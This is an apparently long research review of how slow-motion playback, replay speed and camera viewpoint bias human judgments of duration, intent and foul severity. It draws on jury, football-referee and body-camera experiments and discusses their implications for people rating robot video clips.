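In *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions* (Mather, Sharman and Parsons, 2017), participants watched 30 seconds of people walking along a high street or running in the London Marathon. They then judged whether people in short test clips were moving slower or faster than a natural pace. After slow motion, normal speed looked too fast, and the researchers had to slow the test clips down before they looked natural. Fast-forward video had the opposite effect, and video at almost exactly normal speed had no effect. Mather and Breivik put the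 shift at up to 30% after extended viewing of slow motion.

In another experiment, participants watched walkers and then judged runners, or the other way round. The shift in their judgments depended on how fast the images moved across the eye, regardless of whether the first video was sped up or slowed down. Walkers at normal speed moved across the eye a little more than half as fast as runners, so watching them affected judgments of runners much as watching runners in slow motion did.

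This suggests that adaptation could affect labels even if every clip plays at the correct speed. A rater who has just watched fifty clips of a slow robot arm may think the next arm is moving fast when it isn't. The shift became smaller but did not disappear when the researchers shuffled the rows of pixels in the first video so that no human figures were visible. However, each experiment had only five participants, and those who judged natural pace always judged people, whose pace is familiar.

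At the clip length of the 2017 robot experiments, raters could reach 30 seconds of viewing after ten pairs, though pauses for answering may weaken the adaptation. A blog post by Mather's research group, *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, recommends watching slow-motion evidence for as short a time as possible and avoiding repeated viewing. Adaptation should harm comparisons less than individual scores, because both clips in a pair follow the same batch. It would matter more for a project that asks for a score after each clip and mixes slow and fast tasks.

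### Guessing how long the action took

Viewers who notice that a video is slow or fast tend to underestimate the change. Steinhof and colleagues showed 177 people three videos of a woman at a table rolling dice, pouring tea or lighting candles. Each person saw one video slowed by a factor of 2.3, one at normal speed and one sped up by a factor of 2.3. On average, they estimated the slowdown at a factor of about 1.7 and the speedup at about 1.8, and they judged the speed of the normal video almost exactly.

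The participants also estimated how long each clip took to watch and how long the filmed action had taken in reality. They gave each estimate twice, by typing a number of seconds and by holding down the space bar for the same length of time. They learned only after watching which question they had to answer, which made counting harder. The table shows the average estimates as a percentage of the true duration.

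| Playback | Clip duration, typed | Clip duration, space bar | Original duration, typed | Original duration, space bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow motion | 61% | 60% | 134% | 114% |
| Normal speed | 74% | 70% | 83% | 72% |
| Time lapse | 103% | 81% | 78% | 63% |

People who watched at normal speed underestimated how long the action took, so the fairest way to measure the effect of slow motion is to compare slow-motion estimates with normal-speed estimates rather than with the actual duration. The typed estimates of people who watched in slow motion were about 1.6 times as long as those of people who watched at normal speed.

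The researchers also checked whether people estimated the original duration by mentally multiplying clip duration by speed factor. They multiplied each person's estimates of clip duration and speed factor, then compared the result with that person's estimate of the original duration. On average, the two differed by about 0.15 seconds for time lapse and about a third of a second for normal speed.

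The explanation failed for slow motion. People underestimated the clip's length and overestimated its playback speed, so multiplying their two estimates would have given about the right answer on average. Their typed answers were about two seconds longer than the multiplication predicted, and their space-bar answers were about one second longer. Steinhof and colleagues suggest that people may overcompensate for slow motion, but they did not test this.

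*Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Sperl and colleagues (2021) in which 239 people estimated the real duration of sports actions shown at normal speed or in slow motion. People overestimated the duration in slow motion, but the error disappeared when the researchers told them the playback speed. For example, a four-second throw lasts 16 seconds at quarter speed. A viewer who thinks the video is playing at 0.375 times normal speed will conclude that the throw took six seconds, while a viewer who knows the true speed can work out that it took four.

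The follow-up by Hüttner and colleagues gives weaker support for telling people the playback speed. Doing so again seemed to reduce the error in their duration estimates, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because only about 50 people did this task. Participants also estimated the slowdown fairly accurately at quarter speed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overestimate duration because they underestimate the slowdown. Stating the speed factor still takes little effort and seems to help people estimate durations, but this doesn't show whether it helps them judge behaviour.

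### The shooting, the tackle and the simulated juries

The best-known experiments on whether slow motion makes actions look more intentional are in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016). Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) introduces them with the case of John Lewis, who shot a police officer dead in a Philadelphia doughnut shop in 2007. After his conviction, his lawyer argued on appeal that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look intentional to the jury. The court rejected the argument.

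The first four experiments had 1,610 participants in total. In one, people watched surveillance footage of a robbery that ended in a fatal shooting, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had acted intentionally, an effect called the slow-motion intentionality bias.

The researchers then used the participants' answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people for each speed. At normal speed, 39 juries would have started deliberations unanimously in favour of conviction for first-degree murder, compared with 150 in slow motion.

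This nearly fourfold difference comes from a much smaller change in individual opinions. If each juror independently favours conviction with probability p, all 12 agree with probability p¹². The figures of 39 and 150 therefore correspond to about 76% of individuals favouring conviction at normal speed and 85% in slow motion, a difference of nine percentage points. If seven votes were enough to convict, about 96% of normal-speed juries and more than 99% of slow-motion juries would do so. The size of the measured effect therefore depends heavily on how individual opinions are combined. Preference labels usually record one person's answer, so the nine-point difference is the more useful figure for them.

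Another experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, tested whether the bias extends beyond serious crime. The researchers used a replay from American professional football in which one player illegally tackles another by hitting his opponent's helmet with his own. People who watched in slow motion thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the helmet, had more of a plan to do so and had more opportunity to avoid it.

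Caruso and colleagues attribute these results to how much time the actor seems to have had. A viewer who watches the approach to a tackle in slow motion feels that the player had time to think, and so concludes that he chose to hit the helmet. To test whether viewers were simply misjudging the duration, the researchers told some of them how much time had really passed. This reduced the effect, but people who knew the true time still felt that the actor had longer to act in slow motion, and still saw more intent.

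The team also tested a remedy that broadcasters often use, showing the action at both speeds. In four more experiments, with 2,737 participants, people who saw both versions were less biased than people who saw only slow motion, but they were still biased. According to Chicago Booth, Caruso said that seeing both speeds "helps a little". Adding a normal-speed replay to a slowed clip in a labelling tool would therefore probably reduce this bias but not remove it.

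### Other footage and other questions

Newer studies find the same tendency in different material, but a uniform effect of speed would not explain all their results. Schütz, Betsch and Plessner (2026) ran four studies with 98, 81, 104 and 97 people in *The impact of video speed on intention attribution*. In the last three, people attributed more intention as the video got slower, and the relationship was roughly linear. The fourth study used real sports videos, so the effect does not depend on artificial material.

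Two of the studies added context. In one, bystanders' reactions to the action in the video changed how strongly speed affected judgments of intent. In the other, Schütz and colleagues added crowd noise, and whether the noise was positive or negative made no difference to perceived intent.

Ribatti, Lanciano and colleagues tested much smaller changes of speed in *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias the responsibility judgments* (2024). They used the same five speeds as the football experiment, from 0.88 to 1.12 times normal speed, with 60 people watching at each. The video was 45 seconds of surveillance footage from a bus. One man punches another at the open door, and the victim falls backwards, hits his head on the kerb and lies still. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far the attacker had intended to hit, to hurt and to kill the victim.

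Speed had no significant overall effect on perceived intent. Its effect depended on the verb in the question:

| Question | Average intent at 0.88 | At normal speed | At 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to hit | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Intent to hurt | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Intent to kill | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

People who saw the slowest version rated intent to kill higher than people who saw the fastest, as Caruso and colleagues would predict, but they rated intent to hit lower. Both differences were statistically significant, so the gap between the two ratings was 2.4 points in the fastest version and 0.6 points in the slowest.

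This pattern is weak evidence. The study used only one video, at just 15 frames per second, and the researchers tested many combinations of question and speed, so some differences could be due to chance. The clearest overall effect was on the severity of the attacker's choice, which people rated at about 8.4 in the two slowed versions and about 7.4 in the fastest. If that result is reliable, speed changes too small for most football viewers to notice can make an act look worse.

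Results that depend on context are especially relevant to preference labels. If slowing the video raised all judgments equally, the increase would cancel out between two clips at the same speed. It would not cancel out if its size depended on who else was in the picture, or if slowing the video raised one kind of judgment and lowered another. A project that showed all its clips at the same reduced speed could then get different labels from a project that used normal speed.

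All these experiments asked about blame or intent, whereas raters more often decide which behaviour they like. *The Effect of Slow Motion Video on Consumer Inference* (2021) covers seven studies of real advertisements in which people enjoy a product, including an eye-tracking study and a field experiment on Facebook. Slow motion could make the footage less persuasive and the product less appealing, because the person's behaviour seemed more deliberate and more motivated by an outside reward. An impression of intent can therefore change what people like. The effect may well go in a different direction for robot clips, since a robot isn't trying to please a sponsor.

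### Whether extra time explains the bias

If people see more intent in slow motion because they misjudge how long the action took, correcting that misjudgment should remove the bias. Hüttner and colleagues tested this with four fouls from a college basketball game, lasting 2.6 to 8 seconds, and showed each at normal, half and quarter speed. About half of the participants saw the speed labeled in the corner of the picture. After watching a clip twice, participants rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the foul was and how much time the player had to plan it.

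The researchers planned to analyse 40 people and later repeated the analysis with all 102. In both samples, fouls looked more intentional at quarter speed than at normal speed, and the speed label did not reduce this effect. Among the 102, people who saw the label rated fouls as less intentional overall, but this difference did not grow as the video slowed, so they were not correcting for slow motion. The difference is also less certain because it did not appear in the planned sample of 40.

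The study's effect sizes allow an estimate of how often the bias would show up in a direct comparison. If the differences between a person's ratings at two speeds follow a bell curve, about 61% of people in the full sample would find a foul more intentional at quarter speed than at normal speed, compared with 50% if speed had no effect. At half speed the figure would be about 53%, too close to 50% for the study to detect a difference. The planned sample of 40 gives a higher figure for quarter speed, about 68%, but smaller samples give less stable estimates.

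This is a moderate bias, and it appeared even though each person saw every foul at all three speeds. The follow-ups by Caruso and colleagues in which viewers saw both versions had a similar design. People who saw a foul only in slow motion might show a larger bias.

Like the ratings of intent, the ratings of how much time the player had rose as the video slowed, whether or not people saw the label. People who thought the player had plenty of time also tended to see more intent, with a correlation of .57, but their estimates of the duration in seconds had no clear relation to the intent they saw. Hüttner and colleagues suggest that people may process time in two partly independent ways. One produces an estimate in seconds, which information can correct, and the other produces a feeling of how much time there was, which information does not change.

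This would also explain why the viewers in the shooting experiment could know the true time and still feel that the gunman had longer. Hüttner and colleagues cite Schmidl's related argument that people watch slow motion as if it were real life. They see many moments when the player could have acted differently, although the player experienced no such series of choices.

The evidence that playback speed affects judgments of intent by changing how much time the actor seems to have had is still mostly correlational. Participants rated time and intent together on similar scales, which Hüttner and colleagues note may have encouraged similar answers in both their study and the earlier one. A stronger test would change how much time the actor seems to have had without changing the playback, then check whether judgments of intent also change.

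Slow motion also changes what people can see. Participants in the basketball study failed to spot about 16% of the fouls, and they missed more at normal speed than in slow motion. They could skip rating fouls they had missed, so the averages for different speeds do not cover the same set of judgments. If the fouls missed at normal speed were ones that look deliberate once seen, part of the apparent bias would come from better visibility, but if most of them looked accidental, the true bias would be larger than the study suggests.

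Slow-motion judgments may be more accurate because viewers can see more. Experiments can't check them against the player's real intent, because nobody has an objective measure of it. Hüttner and colleagues mention that people may see too little intent at normal speed and too much in slow motion. Spitz and colleagues, who found that referees gave harsher sanctions after slow motion, could at least compare those sanctions with an expert panel's decisions.

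Some of what raters judge about robots can be checked. A simulator records whether the fingers closed around the cup, and slow motion may well help raters see it. Whether the robot moved carefully or hesitantly is a matter of impression, and slow motion could mislead raters about this by making them feel that the robot had more time. A project that needs both judgments could show a slow clip to ask about the grasp and a normal-speed clip to ask how the robot moved. Different raters should preferably answer each question, since seeing both speeds does not fully remove the bias.

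### Sped-up video

Much less is known about video that plays faster than life. Duration estimates suggest that speeding video up has a smaller effect than slowing it down. In the experiment by Steinhof and colleagues, slowing the video by a factor of 2.3 raised estimates of the original duration by 40 to 50 percentage points compared with normal speed. Speeding it up by the same factor lowered them by only about 5 to 10 points, and the difference was statistically significant only when people used the space bar.

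Raters who watch sped-up clips may therefore give nearly the same estimate of how long a task took as raters who watch at normal speed, and both will probably underestimate it. This may matter if raters are supposed to penalise slowness, because a robot that takes a minute to fold a shirt may seem to take less.

The main evidence on intent comes from the bus footage, which was sped up by a factor of 1.12 at most. Average ratings for intent to kill were slightly lower at that speed than at normal speed, while those for intent to hit and to hurt were slightly higher. Ribatti and colleagues report significant differences between the fastest version and the slowest, but none between the fastest version and normal speed. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a modest increase in speed makes people see less intent.

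Other research suggests that perceived intent may peak at a particular speed instead of falling steadily as movement gets faster. In the four studies reported in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007), participants attributed more intention, thought and intelligence to people, animals, robots and animations that moved at about the speed of natural human movement than to those that moved faster or slower.

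For footage of people, this seems to conflict with the slow-motion experiments. A tackle slowed below human speed should make the player seem less intentional, but viewers thought he was more so. However, whether a robot has intentions at all is a different question from whether a football player meant to hit a helmet. Viewers of the tackle already knew that the player had a mind and were judging what he intended.

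Both questions may be open for robots, and the effect of playback speed could depend on how fast the robot really moves. Suppose a person takes one second to reach for a cup, robot A takes four seconds and robot B takes one. At normal speed, B moves at a human pace and A looks sluggish. At four times normal speed, A moves at a human pace and B finishes in a quarter of a second. If Morewedge and colleagues are right, B should seem more purposeful at normal speed, and A should when the clips are sped up. A rater who prefers purposeful movement could then switch from B to A, even though both clips in each pair play at the same speed.

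## Experiments on replay speed with professional football officials

Professional football officials judge fouls every week, so they might resist the slow-motion bias that Caruso and colleagues found in ordinary viewers. Two studies of elite officials tested this and reached different conclusions. Spitz and colleagues found that referees punished tackles more harshly after watching them in slow motion. Mather and Breivik found no general rise in perceived intent, because slow motion made some incidents look worse and others milder. The studies slowed their clips differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

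### Harsher sanctions for the same tackles

Spitz and colleagues recruited 88 referees from the top competitions of five European countries to judge 60 tackles from matches run by UEFA, European football's governing body. Each referee saw half of the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Each tackle was shown at normal speed to half the group and at quarter speed to the other half. Referees watched each silent clip once and then had ten seconds to choose no card, a yellow card (a caution) or a red card (a sending-off).

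Two former international referees set the reference decisions. When they disagreed, they settled the decision with UEFA's chief refereeing officer. They chose no card for 6 tackles, a yellow card for 36 and a red card for 18.

The 88 referees agreed with these decisions 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether referees were too lenient or too harsh, because it counts a yellow card where the panel chose red the same as a red card where the panel chose yellow.

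To find the direction of the effect, the researchers fitted a model that places every tackle on a severity scale, with one cut-off between no card and a yellow card and another between a yellow card and a red card. Slow motion moved tackles up the scale by 0.90 (standard error 0.21). The scale is in log-odds, so slow motion multiplied the odds of a more severe sanction by exp(0.90), or about 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 3.7.

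For a tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow card, the model puts the severity at 1.84 and the cut-off for a red card at 4.66:

log-odds of a red card = severity + slow-motion effect − cut-off

At normal speed this gives 1.84 − 4.66 = −2.82, which is a 5.6% chance of a red card. In slow motion it gives 1.84 + 0.90 − 4.66 = −1.92, or 12.8%. The same calculation gives the chance of every sanction for a typical referee and a typical tackle:

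| Panel's decision | Playback | No card | Yellow card | Red card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | Normal speed | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| No card | Slow motion | 28% | 69% | 2% |
| Yellow card | Normal speed | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Yellow card | Slow motion | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Red card | Normal speed | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| Red card | Slow motion | 1% | 37% | 63% |

Sanctions could become harsher while overall agreement with the panel hardly changed because slow motion raised agreement on red-card tackles and lowered it on no-card tackles. On yellow-card tackles, the extra red cards replaced decisions to give no card, which were also wrong.

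The mix of tackles therefore affects whether slow motion looks accurate. This set had three times as many red-card tackles as no-card tackles, which favoured harsh judging. If those proportions were reversed, agreement would fall from about 67% to 64%, based on the fitted probabilities for typical tackles.

### Why the university reported higher red-card rates

The researchers' university, KU Leuven, gave higher figures in its press release, *Slow motion makes football referees more likely to give a red card* (2017). For yellow-card tackles, it reported that about 10% of decisions were red at normal speed and 20% in slow motion, compared with 5.6% and 12.8% in the model.

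The model's percentages describe a referee of typical strictness judging a yellow-card tackle of typical severity, whereas the university's percentages are averages over all the referees and all the yellow-card tackles. Strict referees and tackles that almost deserved a red card raise the average a lot, while lenient referees and mild tackles can't lower it much because the chance of a red card is already close to zero.

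To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a third of the judgments have the typical odds of a red card, a third have odds 5.5 times higher and a third have odds 5.5 times lower. At normal speed, the chances of a red card are about 6%, 25% and 1%, which average 10%. In slow motion, they are about 13%, 45% and 3%, which average 20%. The typical chances of 6% and 13% match the model, and the averages of 10% and 20% match the university's figures.

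In both sets, the chance of a red card roughly doubles. The raw shares are better for estimating how many red cards a whole group of referees would give, because real groups include strict referees and judge borderline tackles.

### No general rise in perceived intent

Mather and Breivik tested 80 of the 100 officials who referee or assist in England's top two divisions. The 60 incidents came from foreign leagues so that the officials would not recognise them. The original referees had given a foul without a card in 20 incidents, a yellow card in 20 and a red card in 20.

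Officials watched each incident twice in a row before answering. The two viewings were both at normal speed, both in slow motion, or one of each in either order. Half of the officials saw wide shots, and the rest saw tighter shots from a different camera. They rated the contact as light, medium or heavy, decided whether it was deliberate, and chose a sanction.

The share of "deliberate" answers was 0.563 after two viewings at normal speed and 0.538 after two in slow motion, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported test implies a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 2. Slow motion is therefore unlikely to cause a large general increase in perceived intent for officials and incidents like these.

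The effect of slow motion depended on the severity of the incident, and this dependence was statistically significant for all three questions (contact, intent and sanction). Yellow-card incidents looked milder in slow motion on all three, while red-card incidents looked worse. The choice between wide and tight shots made no significant difference to any of the three.

Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion may help officials tell moderate offences from severe ones. In a University of Lincoln press release, Mather said more strongly that slow motion "can actually help referees to distinguish" between the two.

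That conclusion fits only part of the pattern, because incidents that had earned a foul without a card also tended to look worse in slow motion. Slow motion therefore widened the gap between yellow-card and red-card incidents but narrowed the one between ordinary fouls and yellow-card incidents.

Slow motion also didn't bring officials' sanctions closer to expert opinion. After collecting the data, the researchers asked a panel of senior referees to agree on a sanction for every incident. The officials' sanctions matched the panel's 55.0% of the time at normal speed and 55.4% in slow motion.

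### Whether the order of viewing matters

Officials often watch an incident at both speeds during a video review, so Mather and Breivik also tested whether seeing it in slow motion leaves an impression that a later normal-speed view can't correct. They compared officials who saw slow motion first with officials who saw it second. Both groups answered after seeing the same two clips.

Viewing order made no significant difference to perceived intent or to the sanction, but officials judged contact to be significantly heavier when they saw slow motion first (p = 0.005). Mather and Breivik give this result little weight and conclude that there is little support in the data for an order effect. But the result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three questions, and heaviness of contact is important in judging how serious a tackle was.

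The test does not show the effect of adding a slow-motion replay after a reviewer has seen an incident at normal speed. That would require comparing officials who saw normal speed twice with officials who saw normal speed and then slow motion. The researchers' data include both groups, but they did not report that comparison.

### Time to watch and action to see

The biggest difference between the experiments is that Spitz and colleagues held the action constant, while Mather and Breivik held the viewing time constant. Mather and Breivik also doubled the total viewing time by showing every incident twice.

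| | Spitz and colleagues | Mather and Breivik |
|---|---|---|
| Viewings of each incident | 1 | 2 |
| Action shown at normal speed | 3.1 s | 6 s |
| Action shown in slow motion | 3.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Total viewing time at normal speed | 3.1 s | 12 s |
| Total viewing time in slow motion | 12.3 s | 12 s |

In the study by Spitz and colleagues, referees may have given harsher sanctions because they had nine more seconds to look. A referee who sees a tackle once in three seconds could miss the studs hitting an ankle and give no card. With twelve seconds to watch the same tackle, the referee would be more likely to see the studs and give a yellow or red card. The referee would be harsher because they saw more, without the tackle seeming any more deliberate.

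Extra time to think is a less likely explanation because referees had up to ten seconds to answer at either speed. Those who watched at normal speed could also think before choosing, but they could not look at the tackle again.

In the other experiment, the slow-motion clips showed only about three quarters of a second on either side of the key moment. Officials may not have seen how far a player ran before the tackle, whether the player was chasing the ball or how the opponent landed. A long run-up could make a tackle look more reckless or more deliberate, so removing it could cancel a slow-motion bias. Removing it could also strengthen the bias if the run-up showed an honest attempt to reach the ball.

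Both results could therefore be right. Slow motion might make a tackle look more serious when the clip shows all of it, while a slow, close view of only the contact might make some tackles look worse and others milder.

Spitz and colleagues recognised the problem in their own design and recommended that later studies equalise viewing time. Mather and Breivik did so, but this changed the action shown. Their design suits a study meant to predict the results of video reviews, but not one meant to isolate the effect of speed.

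A better test of speed would show the same 1.5 seconds of action either once at quarter speed or four times in a row at normal speed, so that both versions take 6 seconds to watch. If slow motion still led to harsher sanctions, viewing time and missing context could not be the reason.

Repetition could have its own effect, however. Spitz and colleagues predict that the difference between speeds would persist if referees watched the same foul repeatedly, but they say it could also grow, or shrink as referees notice what they had missed. Researchers could measure the effect of repetition by adding a group that sees the clip once at normal speed.

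### Intent, severity and the choice of standard

Mather and Breivik criticise the sports experiment by Caruso and colleagues for using a single American football tackle and online participants who were not experts. Spitz and colleagues had already made a similar criticism of the participants, and added that a rating of intent from 0 to 100 has no clear link to the decisions referees make.

Mather and Breivik also call the results of Spitz and colleagues mixed, because sanctions changed but agreement with the panel did not. This objection is weak, since harsher sanctions can leave overall agreement almost unchanged, as the fitted chances above show. Spitz and colleagues had warned that accuracy scores can hide a bias in either direction.

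The 2018 paper by Spitz and colleagues adopts Caruso and colleagues' explanation that an action seems more intentional when the player seems to have had more time. It also draws on the psychologist Albert Michotte's experiments, in which one object moved up to another and the second then moved off. At ordinary speeds, people saw the first object launch the second, but at much lower speeds they saw two independent movements. Spitz and colleagues suggest that slow motion disturbs this sense of cause and effect and makes events seem to last longer. However, they measured neither perceived time nor perceived intent, so the referees may instead have thought that the contact was harder.

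The studies' results also differ for yellow-card incidents, which looked worse in one study and milder in the other. This may be partly because the researchers defined "yellow card" differently. Mather and Breivik used the on-field referee's decision, while Spitz and colleagues used the judgment of an expert panel that knew the referee's decision but could overrule it.

Another problem is that the panel could watch at both speeds. If it relied mostly on slow motion, referees who watched in slow motion might have given harsher sanctions because they saw what the panel saw. Spitz and colleagues reply that seeing both speeds reduces the bias, and that agreement with the panel should have risen in slow motion if referees were converging on its decisions. Neither reply is conclusive. In the experiments by Caruso and colleagues, people who saw both speeds were still biased, and overall agreement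 is a poor test because a rise for red-card tackles can be offset by a fall for no-card ones.

However, referees who watched the tackles in slow motion gave harsher sanctions than referees who watched the same tackles at normal speed, and this difference does not depend on whether the panel was right about the correct sanctions.

The analyses differ too. Spitz and colleagues modelled both the referees and the tackles as samples from larger groups, and allowed the effect of speed to vary between them. They found no significant evidence that the effect depended on the panel's decision (p = 0.25), whereas Mather and Breivik found a clear dependence on severity. The earlier study included only six no-card tackles, so it had little power to detect such a dependence.

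Mather and Breivik considered such models complex and hard to interpret, so they averaged the answers to each clip. About ten officials judged each version of a clip under each playback condition. For sanctions, they scored no foul as 0, a foul without a card as 1, a yellow card as 2 and a red card as 3. The averages are easy to follow, but if slow motion led some officials to choose no foul and others to choose a red card, the changes could cancel out. Mather and Breivik published their raw data, so someone could fit the earlier model to the data and see how much of the disagreement remains.

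### Slow motion for deciding whether a foul occurred

Slow motion has a clearer benefit when officials have to work out what happened. In *Does slow motion impact on the perception of foul play in football?*, Spitz, Put and colleagues (2017) showed staged incidents to referees at three levels of expertise. The referees decided whether a foul had occurred and how play should restart, and then which card, if any, to show. Their decisions about the foul and restart matched an expert panel's 67% of the time in slow motion and 56% at normal speed. Speed made no difference to the accuracy of their card decisions.

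The improvement came mainly from corner kicks, where many players push and hold each other at once. Slow motion probably gives referees time to find the right pair of players. It may also help raters notice which object falls in a robot video where several move at once.

Other research on sport suggests that the best speed depends on the task. Spitz and colleagues describe a study in which assistant referees judged offside less accurately when the video played faster. Offside depends on where players are at the moment of a pass, which slow motion makes easier to see. They also describe research in which elite Australian football players chose better actions when clips played faster than real time. One explanation is that the faster clips came closer to reproducing the mental demands of a game.

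*That was a foul!* (Vater, Schnyder and Müller, 2024) also found some benefit from slow motion in a small experiment. Ten amateur referees judged the same 18 situations in slow-motion close-ups, normal-speed wide shots and virtual reality animations. The format mattered only when players pretended to have been fouled, which referees judged more accurately from the slow-motion clips than from the animations. There were only three such situations, and the close-ups changed the camera as well as the speed, so the result is weak evidence about slow motion alone.

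### The rule for video referees

In football, a video assistant referee watches the match footage and can recommend that the referee review a decision. IFAB, which writes the sport's rules, states in its *Laws of the Game 2026/27* that, in general, "slow-motion replays should only be used for facts", such as where an offence took place, where a player made contact and whether the ball was out of play. Officials should use normal speed to judge the intensity of an offence.

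For handball, officials can use slow motion to find the point where the ball touched the arm, but should decide at normal speed whether the contact was an offence.

The rule applies to both the video assistant's check and the referee's pitchside review. It is guidance rather than an absolute ban, since it begins with "in general" and allows the referee to ask for other replay speeds. According to KU Leuven's 2017 press release, IFAB based its guidelines on the study of 88 referees.

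Mather and Breivik suggested in 2020 that IFAB could relax the rule. The current Laws keep essentially the wording they quoted from the 2019/20 edition. The latest changes allow video officials to review more kinds of decision, such as a clearly wrong second yellow card, but do not change the guidance on slow motion.

There is reasonable evidence for using slow motion to decide whether a foul occurred and normal speed to judge its severity. Slow motion helped referees with the first decision, but neither of the two main studies found that it significantly improved agreement with experts about sanctions. Judging severity at normal speed therefore loses little measured accuracy and avoids a possible bias. In the order test, contact looked heavier to officials who had seen slow motion first, so it may be better to judge intensity before watching the slow-motion replay.

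Researchers still consider the effect of replay speed on officials unsettled. In *Penalty kick or not?*, Bauch, Leyhr and colleagues (2026) showed 30 handball incidents to 154 referees, assistants and instructors from German professional football. The clips included slow-motion replays from several angles, and participants could watch them as often as they liked. They agreed with UEFA's interpretation 84.0% of the time but were slightly more lenient, judging 42.9% of incidents punishable compared with UEFA's half. Every participant saw slow motion and might have been even more lenient without it, so these results do not show that slow motion is harmless.

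### Severity ratings and choices between clips

Mather and Breivik's result may be more troublesome for preference labels than that of Spitz and colleagues, though it looks more reassuring. Spitz and colleagues found a general rise in severity, which is a kind of shift that cancels out when two clips are compared. The effect that Mather and Breivik found depended on the incident, so it could change which clip people choose.

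The severity scale from the 2018 model places a typical yellow-card tackle at 1.84 and a typical red-card tackle at 4.29, a gap of 2.45. If raters' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, they would pick the red-card tackle as the worse one 92% of the time at normal speed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow motion adds 0.3 to the severity of no-card and red-card tackles and subtracts 0.3 from that of yellow-card tackles. Raters would then pick the red-card tackle over the yellow-card one about 95% of the time. They would pick the yellow-card tackle over the no-card one only 78% of the time, compared with 86% at normal speed. Slow motion would make the first comparison easier and the second harder, even though both clips in each pair played at the same speed.

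A general rise in severity could still affect labels when raters mark each robot movement as safe or unsafe, because they might mark more borderline movements as unsafe. It is uncertain whether raters would show this shift, since they are not elite referees and would not be judging fouls. Mather and Breivik limit their conclusions to elite officials and leave open whether playback speed also affects supporters or television pundits.

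## Experiments on camera viewpoint in police and courtroom video

The football officials in Mather and Breivik's study judged incidents much the same from wide shots as from close-ups. Views from police and courtroom cameras can differ much more, because one camera may show a person whom another leaves out almost completely. A police officer's chest camera mostly shows other people, and a camera behind an interrogator mostly shows the suspect.

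Camera perspective bias is the tendency to judge a person's conduct differently depending on whom the camera shows. In the best-known experiments, viewers saw more intent or free choice in whoever the camera showed. Early research on confessions found the bias repeatedly, but several recent experiments did not, and a few found shifts in the opposite direction.

### The same incident from the chest and from the dashboard

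Turner and colleagues ran eight experiments comparing body cameras, which film from the officer's position, with dashboard cameras, which film the officer from outside. All the videos were silent. In the first experiment, 250 people watched three real incidents: two shootings and an officer breaking a suspect's car window. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the officer had acted intentionally. The average rating was 5.10 for body-camera footage and 5.61 for dashboard footage.

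That gap is 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen dashboard viewer would see more intent than a randomly chosen body-camera viewer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the camera made no difference. The camera had a larger effect on blame (0.63 standard deviations) and recommended punishment (0.76).

The cleanest comparison comes from two experiments with staged scenes. One actor bumped into another while a body camera and a dashboard-style camera three metres away filmed the same six seconds, so the behaviour was identical in both versions. With male actors and 105 viewers, the average intent rating was 2.66 from the body camera and 3.25 from the other. With female actors and 220 viewers, the averages were 2.79 and 3.58. (The paper gives an effect size of 0.29 for the female actors, but its own averages and standard deviations imply about 0.49.)

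Combining all eight experiments, the researchers estimated a correlation of .30 between camera type and perceived intent (95% confidence interval .21 to .38), or about 0.6 standard deviations. This is probably too high for ordinary body-camera footage, because two of the experiments used special clips that hid the wearer's body completely. The difference in perceived intent was close to a full standard deviation in those two experiments and between about 0.3 and 0.5 in the other six.

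### Taking the officer's side or not seeing the officer

Turner and colleagues considered two explanations for why viewers see less intent in body-camera footage. Viewers might adopt the officer's point of view and want to avoid blame, or they might see less intent because they see little of the officer. In 393 police videos from YouTube, the officer was visible 37% of the time in body-camera footage and 54% of the time in dashboard footage.

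To test the first explanation, the researchers asked some viewers to imagine what the officer was thinking and what they would think in the officer's place. If body camera footage makes viewers more lenient by encouraging them to do this, the instruction should make dashboard viewers more lenient too and narrow the gap. The gap was 0.56 points without the instruction and 0.82 points with it, and the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant.

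Another experiment varied the outcome by telling some viewers that an innocent person had been harmed, for example that the broken car window had injured a baby in the back seat. If viewers identify with the officer, they should have more reason to avoid blame when the outcome is bad, so the camera gap should be larger. The gap was 0.47 points after a bad outcome and 0.23 after a neutral one, again not a significant difference. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, because the gap did change in the predicted direction and, with about 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

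The researchers then tested visibility directly. They filmed actors tipping over a cup, dropping a magazine, kicking over a bin and pulling down a stuffed animal. In some body-camera clips the wearer's arms or feet were visible, and in others no part of the wearer appeared. A follow-up experiment added a photograph of the wearer and a name to the clips without a visible body. These were the average intent ratings:

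| Clip | First experiment (308 people) | Follow-up (425 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Body camera, wearer's body hidden | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| Body camera, body hidden, photograph and name added | not tested | 5.48 |
| Body camera, arms or feet visible | 6.46 | 6.58 |
| Dashboard camera | 6.40 | 6.61 |

Showing the arms or feet removed the gap, while the photograph and name made almost no difference. Turner and colleagues conclude that people attribute more intent to a visually prominent actor.

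Occlusion explains these results at least as well as bias does. A viewer who sees a cup fall but not the hand that tips it has less evidence that the wearer acted on purpose, so a lower rating would be sensible. This would also explain why the photograph failed, since it shows who the wearer is but not how the cup fell. Turner and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that moving arms convey information about how an incident unfolds.

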